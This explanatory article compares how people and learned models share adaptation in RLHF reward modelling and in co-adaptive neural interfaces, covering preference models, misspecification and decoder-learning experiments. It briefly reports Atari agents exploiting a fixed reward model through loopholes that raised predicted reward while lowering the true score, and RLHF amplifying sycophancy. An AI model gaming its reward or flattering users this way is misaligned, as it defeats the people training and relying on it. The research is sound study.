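# Dividing adaptation between people and learned models in reward modelling and preference elicitation

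## How feedback reaches a learned model, and who can adjust

Reward modelling is a machine learning technique for giving a computer system a goal that nobody can write down exactly. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a statistical model estimates from their judgements what they want, and a training algorithm then steers the system towards behaviour that scores well on the estimate. Preference elicitation covers which samples to show people, what to ask them and how to record their answers. Engineers have used the technique on simulated robots, video games and the language models behind chatbots, under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

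All of this assumes that people turn what they want into an answer in a particular way. If they answer differently, the estimate is wrong, and the people, the model or the question has to change. Engineers who connect muscles and brains to machines face much the same choice, and have studied what happens when the user adapts, when the machine adapts and when both do.

### From a preference to a reward model

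A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step, higher for what the person wants more. RLHF is based on the assumption that the person has one. Nobody can observe it, so an algorithm has to estimate it from the person's answers.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the loop from three processes that run at the same time. A policy, the rule by which a program picks its actions, plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot. The software cuts pairs of clips from this behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and sends them to a contractor, who picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. A neural network fits a reward function to all the answers so far, and the policy trains to maximise the estimated reward, producing new behaviour for more clips. Contractors averaged three to five seconds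 per answer and judged less than 1% of what the policy did.

For language models, people compare pieces of text instead of clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model learned from all of them.

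To get from comparisons to numbers, the algorithm needs a preference model: an assumed link between the reward function and the probability that the person prefers one option to another. The standard link is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) is the reward of option A. Statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually speak of Boltzmann rationality, the idea that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward, which for two options comes to the same formula. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

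If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1, which the logistic function turns into 0.73, so the person should choose A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 0 gives an even split, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. On this account, people often make mistakes when two options are close in reward and hardly ever do when they are far apart.

Fitting runs the same calculation backwards. The algorithm looks for the reward estimates that make the recorded answers most probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

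loss = −Σ [ μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum covers all comparisons. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. These values are reversed if they chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. If the current estimate puts A ahead by 1, an answer of "A" adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer of "B" adds 1.31. If 73 answers in 100 favour A, the loss is smallest at a difference of log(73/27), or 0.99, which is almost exactly the true difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

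Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would fit the answers just as well as 2 and 1. The answers don't determine the scale of the rewards either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version of the formula that multiplies the difference by a rationality coefficient β, which is higher for a more reliable person. A careful person who sees a small difference (β = 2, difference 1) then gives the same answers as a less careful one who sees a large difference (β = 1, difference 2).

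### When the person answers by another rule

Suppose A and B are two chatbot replies, B is longer, and the person's choices favour long text by 1.5 units although they get nothing more out of it. Their reward function is unchanged, with r(A) still 2 and r(B) still 1, but they now choose as if the difference were 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and pick A only 38 times in 100. An algorithm that assumes the standard link will fit a difference of −0.5 and rank B above A. More data would not correct this ranking, only make the estimate of −0.5 more precise. The example is realistic, since *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online book on RLHF, lists verbosity and formatting among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

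This is called misspecification, a mismatch between how people produce feedback and how the learning algorithm assumes they do. It can occur without any fault in the person. Someone who chose the better option, A, 100 times out of 100 would also break the standard link, and the loss would keep falling as the estimated difference grew without limit. The size of a preference shows up only in how often people go against it, so a noisy respondent can be more informative than a perfectly reliable one, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out.

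*Human irrationality* (2021) makes a related point about inference from actions. In one example, a simulated person on a grid can see only a few squares ahead and heads for a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Across randomly generated tasks and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. An algorithm can still learn from short-sighted behaviour if it models the short-sightedness correctly.

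Sometimes no reward function fits the preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses. The fourth beats the third in 94% of comparisons, the third beats the second in 64%, and the second beats the fourth in 98%. Under the logistic link, the first two rates would imply that the second beats the fourth about 3% of the time. Fitting still returns a set of rewards, but they can be misleading. In this case, when responses are weighted by how often the language model produces them, the preferences lean towards the first two responses as a group, but the best-fitting reward is lower on average for those two than for the other two.

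These numbers came from a search for a counterexample, not from people, so they show that the reversal can happen but not how often. More generally, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Partial repairs are then worth attempting, because a somewhat more accurate model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error.

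### The same loop in a neural interface

A neural interface turns brain or muscle activity into commands for a device. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes a University of Washington experiment in which the participant wears a strip of electrodes on the forearm and tenses muscles to try to make a blue dot on a screen follow a red one. Software converts the electrical signals into the blue dot's speed and direction.

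Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, supply the vocabulary. The encoder is the user's own mapping from intention to neural activity, and the decoder is the external system that maps the activity to control signals. In the simplest linear case,

signal = E × intention + noise, and movement = D × signal

with E for the encoder and D for the decoder. If E is 2 and D is 0.5, the dot moves as far as the user intends, give or take the noise. If the electrodes slip and E falls to 1, the dot goes half as far. The user can tense the muscle twice as hard, or an engineer can set D to 1, and either repair restores the match.

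Preference learning has the same parts, if the words stretch a little:

| | Neural interface | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the person starts from | An intended movement | A reward function |
| Encoder | From intention to muscle or brain activity | From reward function to stated preference |
| Decoder | From activity to movement of the cursor | From answers to an estimated reward |
| What the person sees next | The cursor | Usually another pair of options |

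The decoder here is the preference model together with its fitting procedure. Each new answer changes the reward estimate, but the assumption about how people answer stays the same. The decoder therefore has not adapted, just as a cursor decoder does not adapt when it computes a new position. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object to this fixed assumption in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, arguing that most human models in reinforcement learning are static, whereas people and systems both accumulate knowledge that changes how they deal with each other.

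### Where the adjustment can fall

Adaptive burden is the adjustment needed to make human feedback and its interpretation match. It can fall on the person, the model or the question, and the example of the long and short replies shows what each would involve.

The person can adapt by changing the encoder. Through instructions or practice, the annotator learns to disregard length and starts choosing A 73 times in 100. Their preferences stay the same, but they report them differently. Alternatively, the model can adapt through a change to the decoder. For instance, adding a term for length to the preference model can split an apparent difference of −0.5 into a length effect of −1.5 and a real difference of 1. Christiano and colleagues made a small change of this kind when they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. For two clips whose rewards differ by 5, the assumption raises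 the predicted chance of a "wrong" answer from 0.7% to 5.6%, so one careless click distorts the estimate less. A third option is to change the question, which leaves both the annotator's habits and the formula alone. For example, the software could show only replies of equal length, so that length bias could not affect the choice.

RLHF researchers have mostly worked on improving the preference model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) worked instead on the people giving preferences and the questions they are asked. They reasoned that even an improved model would not fully match human preferences, because people differ and much of what sways them is hard to model. They studied longer pieces of behaviour, where it matters whether people judge a clip by the reward collected in it (partial return) or by how far the behaviour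 falls short of the best possible (regret).

Several parties can also adjust at once. Merel and colleagues distinguish cases in which only the decoder changes, cases in which only the user learns, and co-adaptation, in which both change during use. Co-adaptation may or may not do better than either kind of learning alone, and it is hard to tell afterwards which side produced a gain. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, observe that engineers directly control only the decoder, and can influence the user only through it and the feedback it gives. The amount of work required of the user has also become a measure of quality. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of interfaces that decode speech, reports the view that the best decoder is the one that supports stable, learnable, low-burden control, even if another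 is more accurate on recorded data.

### Where the parallel is weak

A person steering a cursor sees it miss and can correct the next movement. Madduri and colleagues treat this as the mechanism of user learning, and they cite animal studies suggesting that being told only "correct" or "incorrect", without continuous sensory feedback, may not be enough to drive it. An annotator usually gets even less feedback than a correct-or-incorrect signal. In the commercial arrangement that Lambert describes, a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer's team finds out whether the model improves, while the annotator just sees the next pair of replies.

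One exception is the loop of Christiano and colleagues, in which earlier answers shaped the policy that produced later clips. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that in three games, agents trained against a fixed reward model did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them. The agents with the fixed model found loopholes that raised the predicted reward but lowered the true score. When the model kept learning, annotators could mark down this behaviour as soon as it became common. But they saw only what the agent did, so bad play might mean either that the algorithm had learned the wrong reward from their answers or that the agent was still unskilled.

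Annotators do adjust without seeing any error, but they rely on what they imagine or what somebody tells them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. The InstructGPT contractors had an onboarding process, detailed written instructions and a chat room where researchers answered questions. The researchers based this guidance on their own idea of a good answer, without examining the reward model.

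The other weakness is that preference learning has no visible target. In the forearm experiment the red dot is on the screen, so an experimenter can measure the miss and can estimate the encoder by comparing muscle activity with the positions of target and cursor. Even then, Waggoner (2026) proves in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that different patterns of user behaviour can yield identical encoder estimates while the decoder is changing. In preference learning, the fitted difference of −0.5 describes equally well a person who values A more but leans towards long replies and a person who values B more and has no such lean. Their answers to that comparison are statistically the same, but adding a length term would improve the model for the first person and make it worse for the second.

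Kaufmann and colleagues draw on psychological research which indicates that people often construct their preferences as they answer, so a new question may change the preference as well as their report of it. People also sometimes answer on behalf of someone else. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, labelled prompts written by OpenAI's customers, with instructions to infer as best they could what the customer had wanted.

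## When the decoder is fixed and the person does the learning

The simplest arrangement is to set the decoder once and never change it. A given signal then always produces the same movement, so the user has to do all the adapting by finding the signals that produce the intended movements. In the equations above, D is constant and only E can change.

### Learning a decoder that never changes

Ganguly and Carmena (2009) tried this in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* with two macaques that had electrodes in the primary motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement. Each monkey first moved a cursor by hand from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets around it. The researchers used these movements to fit a linear decoder, which estimates shoulder and elbow angles from a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates. They then restrained the arm, let the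 decoder drive the cursor, and kept the same weights for up to 19 days.

Earlier studies had usually refitted the decoder every day and recorded from a changing set of neurons, so the animals may have had to start learning again each day. To avoid this, Ganguly and Carmena used only neurons they could recognise from one day to the next. They had 15 of these in one monkey and 10 in the other, out of the 75 to 100 they could record in a session.

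Both monkeys became steadily faster and more accurate. In the 19-day experiment, performance levelled off after day 8, and with practice the monkey became accurate from the first minutes of a session. Its neurons' responses also became stable. A motor neuron typically fires most for movements in one direction, called its preferred direction, and 14 of the 15 neurons kept the same preferred direction from day 9 to day 19.

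One monkey even learned to use a decoder that could no longer predict real arm movements, because the researchers had shuffled the decoder's weights among 41 neurons. From the third day to the eighth, the monkey got 94% of trials right and took about 2.5 seconds to reach a target.

Changing the decoder did more harm. A freshly fitted decoder could predict arm movements about as well as the practised one, with only slightly different weights, yet performance dropped when the researchers swapped it in. When they refitted the decoder every day, no stable pattern of neural activity formed. An update that looks harmless on recorded data can therefore make users lose some of what they have learned. However, one monkey learned to use two decoders when the colour of the targets showed which was in use. After four days of practising both, it got 97.5% of trials right with the new decoder and 99% with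 the old one.

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, accepts that the monkeys learned to use a fixed decoder but doubts the account of what their neurons were doing. When a neuron helps to drive the cursor, its apparent preferred direction depends partly on its weight in the decoder, so even meaningless firing would seem to have a preferred direction. The monkeys may also have been pressing against the arm restraint, and the original paper presents no muscle recordings that would rule this out. Neither objection casts doubt on the improvement in cursor control.

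### Which decoders a user can learn

Users can learn to control a shuffled decoder, but *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) found a limit to what they can learn. The researchers recorded 85 to 91 signals from the motor cortex of each of two monkeys. The signals did not vary independently, because neurons in a network excite and inhibit each other and share inputs. About ten dimensions were enough to describe how the signals varied together. The researchers call this smaller space the intrinsic manifold.

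An example with two neurons shows why it matters. Suppose the neurons share an input and always fire at the same rate, and the decoder moves the cursor right when the sum of their rates is high. If an experimenter reverses the rule, the change stays within the manifold, and the monkey can go right by producing its old pattern for "left". If the new decoder instead uses the difference between the two rates, the change goes outside the manifold, and the cursor will not move until the monkey can make the neurons fire at different rates.

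In each session, a monkey first used a comfortable decoder and then switched to an altered one for 400 or 600 trials. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0, for no recovery from the initial drop in performance, to 1, for a full recovery. They analysed 42 sessions with changes inside the manifold and 54 with changes outside it. Both monkeys learned the inside changes significantly better (p < 0.000001 for one and p < 0.001 for the other). When the original decoder came back, the monkeys briefly did worse only after changes inside the manifold, a sign that they had something to unlearn.

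The outside changes were no more disruptive at first, were no further from the original decoder, and did not require larger shifts in the preferred directions of individual neurons. The simplest remaining explanation is that they required new combinations of activity.

These sessions took place within a day, whereas the shuffled decoder took several days to learn. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review by Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), reports that users can compensate for a rotated decoder within tens to hundreds of trials. Decoders that require new correlations between neurons take several days of training, but animals eventually produce the new patterns, so the limit is partly due to time.

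The order in which activity patterns occur may be harder to change. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment in which animals had to produce a natural sequence of motor cortex activity in reverse. They could not, even with a reward and visual feedback on how to proceed. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), a commentary on the work, concludes that such sequences cannot change rapidly, which leaves open whether they could change slowly.

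*Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex* (Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments with a woman with tetraplegia who, unlike a monkey, could explain how she solved the tasks. Her electrodes were in a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning movements, and she controlled a cursor by attempting to move her right wrist. At first the firing of a single neuron determined which of two targets the cursor went to. When the researchers reversed the rule, she succeeded in only 21% of trials until, in the third session, she worked out that she should aim away from the target. Her success rate then rose to 84%.

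In a later task two neurons controlled the cursor, and the researchers looked for a rule under which no direction of aim would work for one of the targets. Her success on that target fell from 89% to 50%, and she did not recover within sessions of about an hour, although she tried aiming in various directions. This result comes from one person with little practice, who saw only where the cursor ended up and not its path. Dadarlat and colleagues also suggest that the parietal cortex may be less flexible than the motor cortex. Her successful strategy in the earlier task is the closest of these cases to an annotator who follows an instruction to disregard length, because she and the annotator both choose differently among responses they can already give.

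### Computing the best decoder in advance

If users can learn many decoders, an engineer can look for the one that will work best once they have learned it. Merel and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem with three equations:

intention: x(t) = P x(t−1) + random change

encoder: y(t) = A x(t) + noise

decoder: x̂(t) = F y(t) + G x̂(t−1)

Here x(t) is where the user wants the cursor at time t, y(t) is the neural signal and x̂(t) is where the cursor goes. P describes how intentions carry over from one moment to the next. A is the encoder, written as E earlier. The decoder has two parts: F weights the new signal, and G carries over some of the previous estimate, which smooths the movement. This decoder is a Kalman filter, a standard method for using noisy measurements to track something that moves.

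The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between x̂ and x. With no other restriction, the best encoder would be an infinitely strong signal, which no brain can produce. Merel and colleagues therefore add a penalty for encoders that are too strong relative to the noise or that would alter the natural correlations between neurons too much:

minimise over A, F and G: average of (x̂ − x)² + λ × penalty(A)

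where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A computer holds A fixed and calculates the best F and G, then holds F and G fixed and improves A, and repeats this until neither step helps.

Co-adaptation is the same procedure with a real person taking the step for A. It ends with an encoder and decoder that the computer could also have considered, so that pair can at most equal the best one. An engineer can therefore do at least as well by finding the best pair beforehand, installing its decoder and leaving it fixed while the user learns the matching encoder.

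In a small example without the smoothing, the user can signal with horizontal or vertical hand movements, with a total strength of at most 1. The intended positions have a variance of 1, so a cursor that never moves has an average squared error of 1. The noise has a variance of 1 in the horizontal signal and 0.25 in the vertical one. If the user moves horizontally out of habit, the best decoder multiplies the horizontal signal by 0.5 and ignores the vertical one, for an error of 0.5. The best pair of movement and decoder uses vertical movements and a multiplier of 0.8, for an error of 0.2.

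The better decoder is harder to use at first. A user who keeps moving horizontally has an error of 1.16, which is worse than leaving the cursor still. But co-adaptation might never find this decoder, because refitting gives vertical movements no weight while the user isn't making them, and the user has no reason to make them while they have no weight.

Merel and colleagues tested the idea on four people, using a motion-tracking camera in place of brain recordings. Software turned body movements into six channels of simulated neural activity, with participants' natural movements usually driving the noisier channels. Each participant tried two decoders in three such set-ups, with a few minutes to explore and about three minutes to hit as many targets as possible. One decoder was fitted to the participant's natural movements and the other was computed in advance. The precomputed decoder did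 better in nearly every comparison. The main exceptions were two participants whose natural movements happened to produce a clear signal in one set-up. Participants always used the precomputed decoder second, so its results may have benefited from practice, but it also did better with two further participants who alternated between the decoders.

Both decoders were fixed, however. Nobody in the experiment used an adaptive one, so the claim about co-adaptation rests on the mathematics, which assumes that:

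- the encoder is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the decoder is a Kalman filter
- the engineer knows the statistics of the noise and of the intended movements, and these stay the same
- the user is trying to minimise the same squared error as the engineer
- the penalty correctly describes which encoders the user can learn, and the user finds the best of them
- the computer really does find the best pair.

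Merel and colleagues reply that co-adaptive methods also depend on these assumptions, though less openly, because an engineer who misjudges how users learn will also update the decoder badly. That is a fair point, but an adaptive decoder, unlike a fixed one, can correct a wrong estimate of the noise during use.

### A theorem in favour of co-adaptation

Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, proves a result that seems to point the other way. The setting is more general. Intentions come from a countable set, such as a list of commands, and the encoder and decoder need not be linear. The decoder has no access to the intentions, and the user's loss, the measure of how bad each error is, need not be squared error. Rabadi compares the total loss under co-adaptation with the lowest total loss that the user could achieve through some given fixed decoder. Over T steps, co-adaptation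 wins with probability at least 1 − δ if

co-adaptive loss + ℓM√(2T log(2/δ)) < Σ ε(t)

The right side is the sum of the smallest expected losses at each step with the fixed decoder. The second term on the left is a margin that allows for chance variation. In that term, ℓ limits how much changing one output can alter the total loss, and M increases with how strongly each step depends on earlier ones.

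Suppose each error counts as 1, ℓ and M are both 1, and δ is 0.05. Over 1,000 steps, the margin is about 86. If the fixed decoder would lead to at least 200 expected errors even when used as well as possible, the guarantee applies only if co-adaptation makes no more than 114. Over 100 steps with 20 expected errors, the margin is 27, so the guarantee would not apply even if co-adaptation made no errors.

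The guarantee is conditional, and Rabadi acknowledges that the right-hand side is usually unknown. The paper also gives no algorithm that meets the condition. The proof has a further problem. It bounds the loss for one sequence of encoders and then takes the best sequence in hindsight, a step that needs a wider margin when there are many encoders to choose from. The argument is sounder for a user who must choose each signal without knowing what comes next.

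The two results are compatible because Merel and colleagues compare co-adaptation with the best possible fixed decoder, while Rabadi compares it with any given fixed decoder. In the hand-movement example, a user with the horizontal decoder can never get the error below 0.5, so a co-adapting pair that reaches 0.2 does better. The same pair can at best match the vertical decoder. In practice, it matters whether the engineer can tell in advance that the vertical decoder is better, which requires knowledge of the noise and of what the user is trying to do.

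Both analyses also assume that the user of a fixed decoder responds to it as well as possible. Real users may fall short, like the woman whose success rate stayed at 50%. An adaptive decoder could have moved towards patterns she was able to produce, and neither analysis counts this advantage.

### When a fixed decoder is enough

The theory and experiments suggest that a fixed decoder is enough if the engineer can choose a good one beforehand, the user can learn it in the time available, and the signals do not drift. The first condition is hard to meet even for cursor control, and harder in reward modelling, where the user's goal is what has to be estimated.

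Drift can make a well-chosen decoder a poor one. If the noise in the vertical channel rises from 0.25 to 4, the error with the vertical decoder rises from 0.2 to 2.6, and the user cannot remove the noise. Refitting the decoder to the horizontal channel would reduce the error to 0.5.

How often this happens depends on the signal. Dadarlat and colleagues note that recordings of single neurons tend to drift with current electrodes, while features of whole populations are steadier. Ganguly and Carmena avoided the problem by selecting stable neurons, and Sadtler and colleagues by recalibrating every day. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, followed two people for 1,106 and 871 days and found lasting structure in their neural activity. But the researchers had to mathematically align recordings from different days,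 an adjustment on the machine's side.

*Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* describes how a competitor in the Cybathlon, a contest for people who use assistive technology, trained with a non-invasive brain interface. After more than a year without using it, he performed as well as before, with no recalibration. But Schaeffer and Aksenova (2018), who considered motor interfaces in general in *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*, found that researchers had tried relying on user learning alone only in preclinical work with implanted electrodes. They took the limits on what users can learn as a reason to let the decoder adapt as well.

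## When person and decoder adapt at the same time

An adaptive decoder takes over some of the user's work, but the user is then learning to control something that keeps changing. Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys formed no stable pattern of neural activity when the decoder changed every day. However, Madduri's *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024) cites later experiments on animals and people in which stable patterns did form while the decoder was adapting. Users still have to learn, though. In one study Madduri reviews, 22% of 168 beginners could not control a brain interface efficiently even with an adaptive decoder, possibly because they could not change the features of brain activity it relied on.

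With two learners, an engineer has to work out how they will divide the work and whether they will ever settle down.

### How the two sides divide the work

Madduri's model, developed with Burden and Orsborn, treats co-adaptation as a game. In mathematics this means any situation in which several parties each try to reduce their own cost and the outcome depends on what all of them do. In the simplest version, a single muscle signal moves a dot along a line. If the target is at position t, the user produces the signal Et and the decoder puts the dot at DEt, so the dot misses by t(1 − DE). The costs are

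user's cost = t²(1 − DE)² + aE²

decoder's cost = t²(1 − DE)² + bD²

The user and the decoder each adapt to reduce both the error and their own effort, and the penalties a and b set how much effort counts. The user's effort is muscle or brain activity. The decoder's "effort" is only the size of its multiplier. A larger multiplier is no more work for a computer, but an engineer may still want to limit it.

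The game is in equilibrium when neither side can lower its own cost by changing alone. This requires the slope of the user's cost with respect to E, and of the decoder's cost with respect to D, to be zero:

t²D(1 − DE) = aE

t²E(1 − DE) = bD

Multiplying these two equations together and cancelling DE from both sides gives t⁴(1 − DE)² = ab. The square root has to be positive, because otherwise the two sides of each equation would have opposite signs. Therefore

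DE = 1 − √(ab)/t²

To find how the work is divided, multiply the first equation by E and the second by D. Their left sides are then identical, so aE² = bD². For positive E and D,

E/D = √(b/a)

Madduri works out the case of equal penalties, and the same steps apply when they differ. With t = 1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, √(ab) is 0.2 and DE is 0.8, so the dot covers 80% of the distance to the target. E is twice D, at 1.26 against 0.63. The user does more because the user's effort is cheaper. (The figure of "twice" depends on the units of the muscle signal, so it is more useful for comparing two set-ups than for judging whether one is fair.)

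The solution exists only if √(ab) is smaller than t². Otherwise the penalty on effort outweighs any improvement in tracking, and the only equilibrium is for both sides to do nothing. A mirror-image solution also exists, with D and E both negative. The user then pushes away from the target and the decoder reverses the signal, which works equally well.

Without penalties (a = b = 0), every pair with DE = 1 puts the dot exactly on the target. For example, the screen looks the same with E = 4 and D = 0.25 as with E = 0.25 and D = 4, although the user's signal is 16 times stronger in the first case. An engineer who measures only tracking error cannot tell these cases apart, and an algorithm that minimises only tracking error could settle on either.

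Even tiny penalties determine how the work is divided. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.004, the dot gets 99.8% of the way to the target, and E is still twice D. The remaining distance depends on the product of the penalties, while the division of work depends on their ratio, so in principle an engineer can shift work between the person and the decoder with hardly any loss of accuracy.

The engineer can set only b, since a belongs to the user. With t = 1 and a = 0.1, the equilibrium changes as follows:

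| Decoder penalty b | User's encoder E | Decoder D | Share of the distance covered, DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher penalty b weakens the decoder, and at first the user compensates in part by making more effort. Once b exceeds 2.5, the decoder is so weak that the user gains little from this effort and reduces it, and at b = 10 neither adapts.

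### How fast each side should learn

To model how the two sides might reach equilibrium, Madduri assumes that both adjust by gradient descent. At each step, E and D each move in the direction that lowers their own cost, by the slope times a learning rate α. The user doesn't need to know the decoder's settings to do this. In Madduri's simulations, each side estimates the slope by making small random changes and observing how its own cost changes, and the pair still reaches the predicted equilibrium.

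In this model, the slopes that the person and the decoder follow are also the slopes of a single function, the squared miss plus both effort terms. Both therefore move downhill on the same function, each adjusting only its own variables, so they cannot lead each other in endless circles as long as their steps are small.

To find out how small, Madduri takes a = b = 0.5 and t = 1, for which E and D are both 0.71 and DE is 0.5. Near this equilibrium, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 2α. These multipliers are the eigenvalues of the linearised system, which approximates the equations near equilibrium. With α = 0.25, each step halves the distance. With α = 0.5, the multiplier is 0, which gives the fastest convergence. With α = 0.9, it is −0.8, so E or D overshoots and ends up 80% as far away on the other side. With α = 1.1, it is −1.2 and the overshoots grow. The pair converges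 if the user's rate and the decoder's rate are both between 0 and 1.

In this example, neither side's limit depends on how fast the other learns, but only because DE is exactly 0.5. For the earlier penalties of 0.1 and 0.4, the same calculation gives a limit on the decoder's rate that falls as the user's rate rises, from 0.49 when the user's rate is 0.1 to 0.37 when it is 1 and 0.24 when it is 1.5.

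The reason is that both sides correct the same miss. Suppose there are no penalties, t and E are 1, D is 0.9, and both rates are 0.5. The dot falls 10% short. If only the user adjusts, it falls 2% short on the next attempt, and if only the decoder adjusts, it lands on the target. If both adjust, it overshoots by 9%.

The same can happen with the two chatbot replies, where the annotator's length bias of −1.5 made a true difference of 1 look like −0.5. The annotator may learn to disregard length just as the model starts to correct for it. The annotator's answers then reflect the true difference, but the model adds 1.5 and estimates 2.5. Until someone refits the length term, the model predicts that the annotator will choose the shorter reply 92 times in 100 instead of 73.

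Madduri describes an earlier model by Müller and colleagues (2017) with a similar conclusion. They treated person and machine as two linear systems that share one loss and gradually estimate each other's behavior. They tested the model on people tracking a target in one dimension with a computer mouse. As the model had predicted, people performed best when the decoder's learning rate was within a certain range, and decoders that learned slowly led to smaller errors than those that learned fast.

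De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, studies learning rates in a system where the interface has no information about the target. The interface converts a simulated user's body movements into a cursor position with fewer dimensions. The user's reward for a movement is the fraction of its power that affects the cursor. If the user moves 3 units in a direction that affects the cursor and 4 in a direction that doesn't, the reward is 9/25, or 0.36. The user repeats rewarding movements more often, while the interface shifts towards the directions in which the user moves most.

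A learning rate in this model sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The user's rate is also multiplied by the reward, so the user learns little from unsuccessful movements. De Santis simulated various combinations of learning speeds and concluded that co-adaptation is better than user adaptation alone. This does not contradict Merel and colleagues, whose result concerns the best possible fixed decoder. But the conclusion depends on the simulated user. De Santis checked the model's plausibility against recordings from an earlier experiment, and had to add a term to stop the simulated user from learning degenerate habits, such as moving only along one line.

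An engineer can also try to speed up the user's learning instead of slowing the decoder down to the user's pace. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training*, did this with an interface that reads brain activity through the scalp while people imagine movements. Learning to control such a device usually takes weeks or months, partly because beginners who fail do not know what to change. The software therefore measured how clearly the decoder could classify the signal after each attempt. It then displayed an instruction to "copy" the signal if it was clear, or to try something "new" if it was not.

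Wang and colleagues describe the user's progress with the probability that a good signal follows a good one and the probability that a poor signal follows a poor one. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio of good to poor signals settles at (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5, so about 71% of signals are good. The "copy" instruction is meant to raise the first probability and the "new" instruction to lower the second.

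The decoder also gave more weight to clear signals, because the user could learn to produce more of them, whereas many classifiers concentrate on the examples they find hardest. In experiments with 18 healthy people, average accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary co-adaptation, in which the decoder and the user learn in turns. The method changed both the feedback and the decoder, so these averages do not separate the effects of the two changes.

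### An experiment with forearm muscles

Madduri tested the game's predictions in the forearm experiment described earlier, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, according to Gillam. Fourteen people without known motor disorders wore an array of 64 electrodes on the forearm and tracked a target that moved unpredictably in two dimensions. Each completed 16 five-minute trials. The decoder, a table of 128 weights that turned the 64 signals into horizontal and vertical velocities, started every trial with random values.

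About every 20 seconds, the software calculated which decoder would have minimised the sum of velocity error and a penalty on the size of the weights over the preceding 20 seconds of data. This calculation assumed that the user had been trying to move the dot to the target. The software then moved the actual decoder a quarter of the way towards the calculated one in the slow condition and three quarters of the way in the fast condition. The penalty was either low or ten times as high, and the random starting values were either positive or negative. Every participant tried each of the eight combinations twice.

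Madduri estimated the user's encoder by fitting a linear regression to each 20-second stretch. The regression predicted the muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and from the errors in the dot's position and velocity. Feeding the predicted signals through the decoder reproduced the dot's path fairly well, with an R² of 0.72 for position and 0.75 for velocity (1 would be a perfect match).

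Tracking improved during the trials, and the table shows how the decoder's settings affected the result:

| Change to the decoder | Effect on tracking | Effect on the estimated encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fast instead of slow updates | Less improvement within a trial (p = 0.0001) | Changed less during a trial |
| High instead of low penalty | No significant difference (p = 0.33) | Larger, meaning more muscle effort |
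| Negative instead of positive starting weights | No significant difference (p = 0.67) | No significant difference in size |

Fast updates also moved the pair further from the condition for perfect tracking, in which the encoder exactly reverses the effect of the decoder. Madduri interprets this to mean that the decoder was changing too quickly for the users to match it.

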